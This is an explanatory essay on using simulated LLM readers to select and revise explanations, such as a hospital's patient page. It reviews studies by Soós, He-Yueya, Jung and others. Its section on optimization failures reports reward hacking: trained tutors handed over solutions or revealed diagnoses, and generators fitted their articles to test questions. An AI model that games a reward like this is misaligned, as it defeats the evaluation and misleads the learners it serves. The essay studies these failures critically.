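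This doesn't yet show that the quality of the explanation mattered. The novice retried a question immediately after training on a message about it, and there was no control with an irrelevant explanation, like the one that identified the simulated pupils who accept any correction. Training also changes the model's weights, whereas a patient reads a page once. An explanation that works well as training material might be hard to read, and one that is easy to read might work poorly as training material.

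If the editor skips the retraining and puts the page in the altered model's prompt, the model can still take the answer from the text, as the simulated fifth-graders did, even though unlearning removed its knowledge of relative risk. Unlearning lowers the score before reading and a memory limit lowers the score after it, so a realistic knowledge gain probably requires both. Song and colleagues' novice had no memory limit, and Balog and Bakken's pupils kept all of their models' prior knowledge.

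## Choosing and rewriting explanations with simulated readers

Writers use simulated readers to select explanations and to revise them. In selection, a person or a model writes several drafts, the simulated reader takes a test on each, and the editor keeps the draft with the highest score. A simulated patient that scores 20 points too high is still useful for this if it ranks the drafts correctly. Correct ranking isn't enough for revision, in which the simulated reader lists what it didn't understand and the writer changes those passages. The list has to identify the passages that would confuse real readers.

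### How much a weak ranking helps

Let r be the correlation between the simulated and real scores of rival drafts of the same text. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, the chance that the simulator picks the better of two drafts is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

If simulated and real readers' scores are jointly normal with correlation r, the simulator would pick the better of two explanations 50% of the time when r is 0, 67% when it is 0.5 and 86% when it is 0.9. The gains of Soós and colleagues' simulated readers correlated with those of real students at 0.263, which would make the simulator right 58% of the time.

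With n drafts, the chosen one beats the average draft by

$$\text{advantage} = r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' real scores and m is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. For four drafts, m is about 1.03. If σ is 10 points, a perfect simulator gains the editor 10.3 points and one with a correlation of 0.263 gains 2.7. A weak simulator is therefore better than nothing on average, which is useful to somebody who has to sort thousands of drafts. An editor with a single page should expect to pick the worse of two drafts about four times in ten.

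Even this may be optimistic, because the 0.263 describes how gains vary between topics, not between drafts on the same topic.

### A generator trained on selected drafts

Soós and colleagues tested selection on a large scale. They had a model write several news articles for each of 2,747 scientific abstracts, then used their simulator, in which personas answer questions from a short memory of the text, to estimate how much readers would learn from each article. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the articles with a positive simulated gain. This criterion is lenient, since an article meets it if simulated readers answer even slightly more questions correctly after reading it than before.

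They compared the trained model with the same small model prompted to draft an article and then, in a second prompt, to revise it as a senior editor would. Online participants read articles from both on 20 topics and answered six questions per topic before and after reading, which gave 640 results. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two generators were equally good.

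| Measure | Draft-and-revise prompts | Trained on selected articles | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 0.410 | 0.424 | +0.014 | |
| Correct after reading | 0.855 | 0.881 | +0.026 | .032 |
| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | +0.011 | .695 |
| Normalized gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | +0.058 | .048 |
| Simulated normalized gain | 0.330 | 0.378 | +0.048 | .040 |

Readers of the new articles scored higher afterwards, but about half of that advantage existed before they read anything. Their raw gain was larger by one fifteenth of a question on a six-question test, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

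The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is modest. It comes mostly from normalized gain, for which a second analysis that allows for differences between readers and topics gives a stronger result (p = .015). But readers answered nearly nine in ten questions correctly after reading, and normalized gain is unstable so close to the maximum score. Calculating it from the mean scores in the table also reduces the difference from 0.058 to about 0.04. Soós and colleagues introduce normalized gain as a robustness check on raw gain, then treat it as the main outcome in this experiment.

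Participants had a much clearer preference. With the abstract in front of them, they chose the new article over the other in 87% of comparisons. Of those who gave a valid reason, 62% cited accuracy and 25% clarity. This is good evidence that the new articles represented the research better. But news readers wouldn't have the abstract, and a preference for accuracy doesn't show that anyone understood more.

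#### What the simulator got right

The simulator correctly predicted which generator's articles would teach more, and its estimate of the difference was close, but its estimates of each generator's gains were less than half the human values. This supports the idea that a simulator can rank correctly even when its estimates of the gains are badly wrong. However, the experiment compared only two generators, so a random guess would have had an even chance of picking the better one. Across topics, the simulated and human gains were only weakly correlated.

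The human experiment also doesn't show that selection caused the improvement. It compared a model trained on thousands of examples with one that was only prompted, so training on unselected articles might have worked as well. Soós and colleagues did train a model on unselected articles, but they tested it only with simulated readers. The average raw gain was 0.149 for that model and 0.168 for the model trained on selected articles. The same simulator had selected those articles, so the evaluation was partly circular. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* lists this kind of circularity among the hazards of simulated students, because training can exploit biases shared by the models acting as student and judge. Having people read articles from both trained models would settle whether selection caused the improvement.

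The choice of baseline also matters. A language model picked the draft-and-revise prompts as the strongest of three baselines, which included news articles by journalists. But in the same paper, a language model's ratings of articles correlated with people's at only 0.19, so the journalists' articles may have been harder to beat.

The results justify using simulated gain to filter drafts when there are too many for people to read and people will test the final product, but not to choose between two versions of the hospital's page.

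### Selecting again and again

In 2024, He-Yueya and colleagues used a model's predictions to improve worksheets over many rounds. GPT-4 wrote worksheets on algebra word problems, and GPT-3.5 predicted how a weak eighth-grader would score on six test problems after using each one. In each of 19 rounds, GPT-4 received up to eight earlier worksheets with their predicted scores and wrote three new ones to raise the score. Its prompt explained how the score was calculated but didn't include the test problems. The same kind of prediction had earlier reproduced part of the expertise reversal effect.

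The starting worksheet had a predicted score of 20 out of 100. Scores rose over the rounds before levelling off, and one new worksheet reached 87. To check the predictions, He-Yueya and colleagues asked people with teaching experience to compare pairs drawn from ten of the worksheets and say which would better improve a student's test performance. The 56 who passed an attention check gave 270 ratings, and the correlation between their preferences and the predicted scores was 0.661. Because there were only ten worksheets, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.91.

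Teachers sometimes saw no difference between worksheets with predicted scores from 60 to 90. GPT-3.5's scores apparently distinguished poor worksheets from decent ones, but much of the later rise in predicted scores may not have reflected better worksheets. Or the scores may have reflected real differences that the teachers missed. No students used the worksheets, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

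Picking the highest of many uncertain scores also exaggerates the winner's quality, even if the writer exploits nothing. Suppose that 57 worksheets (three in each of 19 rounds) would all lead to a real score of 70, and that the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest predicted score would be about 81, entirely by luck. An editor should therefore have a fresh group of readers test the chosen draft before reporting its score.

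### Sending complaints back to the writer

Selection can't help if every draft leaves "relative risk" unexplained. A complaint about the term could. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *No Reader Left Behind*, built a system that writes plain-language summaries and revises them in response to simulated readers:

1. A model identifies the document as a research paper, policy report, bill or patent. A second model, prompted as an expert in that field, writes a summary.
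2. Three simulated readers list unknown terms, sentences that lack context and confusing sentences. One is a fourth-grader who knows about 3,000 words, one an adult non-native speaker of English, and one a person with attention difficulties.
3. The system keeps up to three complaints of each kind, giving priority to those that several readers made.
4. The expert proposes a simpler word, a short explanation or shorter sentences for each complaint, or replies that it has too little information.
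5. An editor model makes the changes, and the simulated readers receive the new version. The system normally does this twice.

With GPT-4o and 500 biomedical papers, two rounds lowered the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 17.7 to 10.9, still above the grade of 6 to 8 recommended by the American guidelines that inspired the system. An automatic measure of consistency with the source rose from 55.5 to 72.9. Word overlap with human-written summaries fell from 46.9 to 42.8, which may reflect lost content, different wording or both.

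The lower Flesch-Kincaid grade is weak evidence that the simulated readers found what confuses people. Under their prompts, the fourth-grader can flag a word for having three or more syllables, and the reader with attention difficulties flags any sentence of more than 15 words. Flesch-Kincaid grades are also based on word length and sentence length, so a short program that flagged long words and sentences could have guided similar revisions.

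A single instruction to simplify, with no simulated readers, lowered the grade even further. With Llama 3.1 8B, it produced summaries of biomedical papers at grade 12.6, compared with 15.2 for the full system, but they overlapped less with human-written summaries (37.5 compared with 41.6). Jung and colleagues conclude that the single instruction simplifies by removing information, and that their system better balances simplifying the text with keeping its information.

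#### Three readers or one?

Jung and colleagues report that all three readers shared only 7% to 18% of the unknown terms, and conclude that the readers complement one another. However, they divide the number of shared terms by the combined length of the three lists, so even three identical lists would score only 33%. Depending on the type of document, 35% to 62% of the terms flagged by the reader with attention difficulties were also on both other lists.

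Using all three readers gave the lowest Flesch-Kincaid grade of any combination for patents and the highest for bills. For biomedical papers, the fourth-grader alone did about as well as all three together. No run used a reader without a persona, so how much the personas contributed is unknown.

#### Who judged the summaries

Three undergraduates, all non-native speakers with intermediate English, compared the new system's summaries of 80 documents with those of another multi-agent system, AgentSimp. They preferred the new system's summary 72% of the time. This is the system's best evidence from human readers, because they belonged to a group it simulates.

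Two fifth-graders and one sixth-grader also took part. They had limited English, so they differed from the simulated fourth-grader in language as well as age, and they saw only summaries on familiar topics. They preferred the new system about 61% of the time, but they judged ten documents each, and about 30 judgments are too few to rule out an even split. Nobody with attention difficulties took part, for ethical and clinical reasons. Agreement among the judges was generally low, and none of them took a comprehension test.

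The human comparison also doesn't show whether the complaints helped, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Comparing the first summary with the revised one would have isolated the effect of revision. It would be even more useful to have pupils underline what they don't understand in the first summary, then check whether the simulated pupil flagged the same passages.

#### A fair complaint and a poor repair

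Even a correct complaint can lead to a bad revision. One first summary said that 23 government agencies had reduced their office space and 7 had increased it, then gave the numbers as 16 and 7. The numbers make sense only if 23 is the total. The simulated fourth-grader and non-native speaker both flagged the sentence as confusing. The expert model reworded it, but the final version still gave both 23 and 16 as the number of agencies that had reduced their space. A human editor given the same complaint would probably have checked the figures.

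### How optimizing for a simulated reader goes wrong

A writer that gets many attempts to please a simulated reader can find changes that raise its score without helping people.

#### Answers without understanding

The best measurements of this come from tutoring. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained tutors by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The reward was the normalized gain of the student, a small language model that had no persona and made genuine mistakes. To stop tutors from earning the reward by giving away answers, the researchers tested the student on a new version of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said.

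A tutor trained with only this reward still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. Its student gained as much as the students of tutors trained not to, so the reward no longer favoured giving away the answer but didn't discourage it either. Macina and colleagues therefore added two pass-or-fail conditions: everything the tutor says must be correct, and it must not hand over the solution. In medical education, *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports that in early experiments a tutor rewarded for its students' success similarly learned to reveal the diagnosis too soon.

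A hospital page is supposed to give answers, so stating them is not a fault. The risk is that the page covers the test questions and neglects everything else. This can be hard to distinguish from a real improvement, as the articles in Soós and colleagues' experiment show. One test question was whether volcanic products between basalt and rhyolite in composition were common at Yellowstone during a certain period. The trained model's article said they were absent, while the competing article discussed both rocks without saying so. The added fact may be worth knowing, but the same program wrote the questions for training and for the final test, so the model could have learned which kinds of fact the questions tend to cover. Soós and colleagues warn that optimizing directly for simulated gain could fit articles more closely to the generated questions and to quirks of the simulator.

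An editor can reduce this risk by withholding some questions from the writer and using them only to test the final draft. It helps if a different person writes these questions, since two sets from one source may miss the same problems.

#### Mistakes that the reward doesn't catch

Yang and colleagues trained a chess tutor with GPT-5.4 playing the student, rewarding advice that led the simulated student to a better move. Expert players found 71.6% of the trained tutor's responses free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before this training, although they rated the trained tutor's guidance slightly higher. If each of the 74 annotations covered both versions of the tutor, the difference in accuracy is only three responses and may be due to chance. But a strong simulated student can find a good move despite a wrong explanation, and the reward would not penalize the error.

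A tutor trained with the researchers' own simulator, which had learned from real players, reached 90.5%. The tutor's training reward also penalized misdescribing the board, so the improvement can't be credited to the more realistic simulated student alone.

#### Missing background

Explaining the word "anticoagulant" does not help a simulated patient that can already interpret it. If the editor's score also rewards brevity, the explanation only lowers the score, and repeated optimization will tend to delete it. Macina and colleagues' reward, for example, decreases as the tutor uses more words. The deletion is an inference from how such scores work, not a measured effect.

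Of the roughly 44,000 complaints that Jung and colleagues collected, 86% were about unknown terms and fewer than 2% about missing context. On biomedical papers, the simulated non-native speaker flagged 4,626 terms but only six sentences that lacked context. It seems more likely that the model rarely flagged gaps it could fill itself than that the summaries contained most of the background people need. Missing background is harder to detect than a long word because it isn't on the page.

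#### Lost nuance

Simplification can also remove distinctions that the test doesn't check. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, "tax expenditures" became "tax breaks given to certain groups", which omits the idea that forgoing revenue is much like spending it. A third round of revision made summaries easier to read according to the readability formulas but further reduced their overlap with the human-written ones, so the system normally stops after two.

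Soós and colleagues warn that optimizing for knowledge gain could sacrifice nuance, uncertainty and scientific caution. People in their study rated the trained model's articles slightly higher for accuracy, so the warning concerns what stronger optimization might do. On the hospital's page, a revision might change "may reduce the risk of stroke" to "prevents strokes". This would make a question about the drug's purpose easier to answer, and simulated patients are unlikely to complain that it is too confident. The doctor who wrote the page could list the qualifications that must stay and check every revision against the list.

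#### Rewards based on human decisions

Another approach replaces the persona with a model trained on people's decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains five small neural networks to predict the decisions people make after reading a text and an explanation of it, and uses the predictions as the reward for a model that writes explanations. The method includes a test on texts held out from training and a comparison with a version given only the text. The comparison matters because a simulator that predicts equally well without the explanation can't be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

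Such a simulator is still reliable only for explanations like those it learned from. As the writer improves its score, its explanations may become less like those the human readers saw, and the simulator's predictions then become guesses. A hospital using this method would need to collect new answers from patients as its pages changed, starting with the highest-scoring pages.
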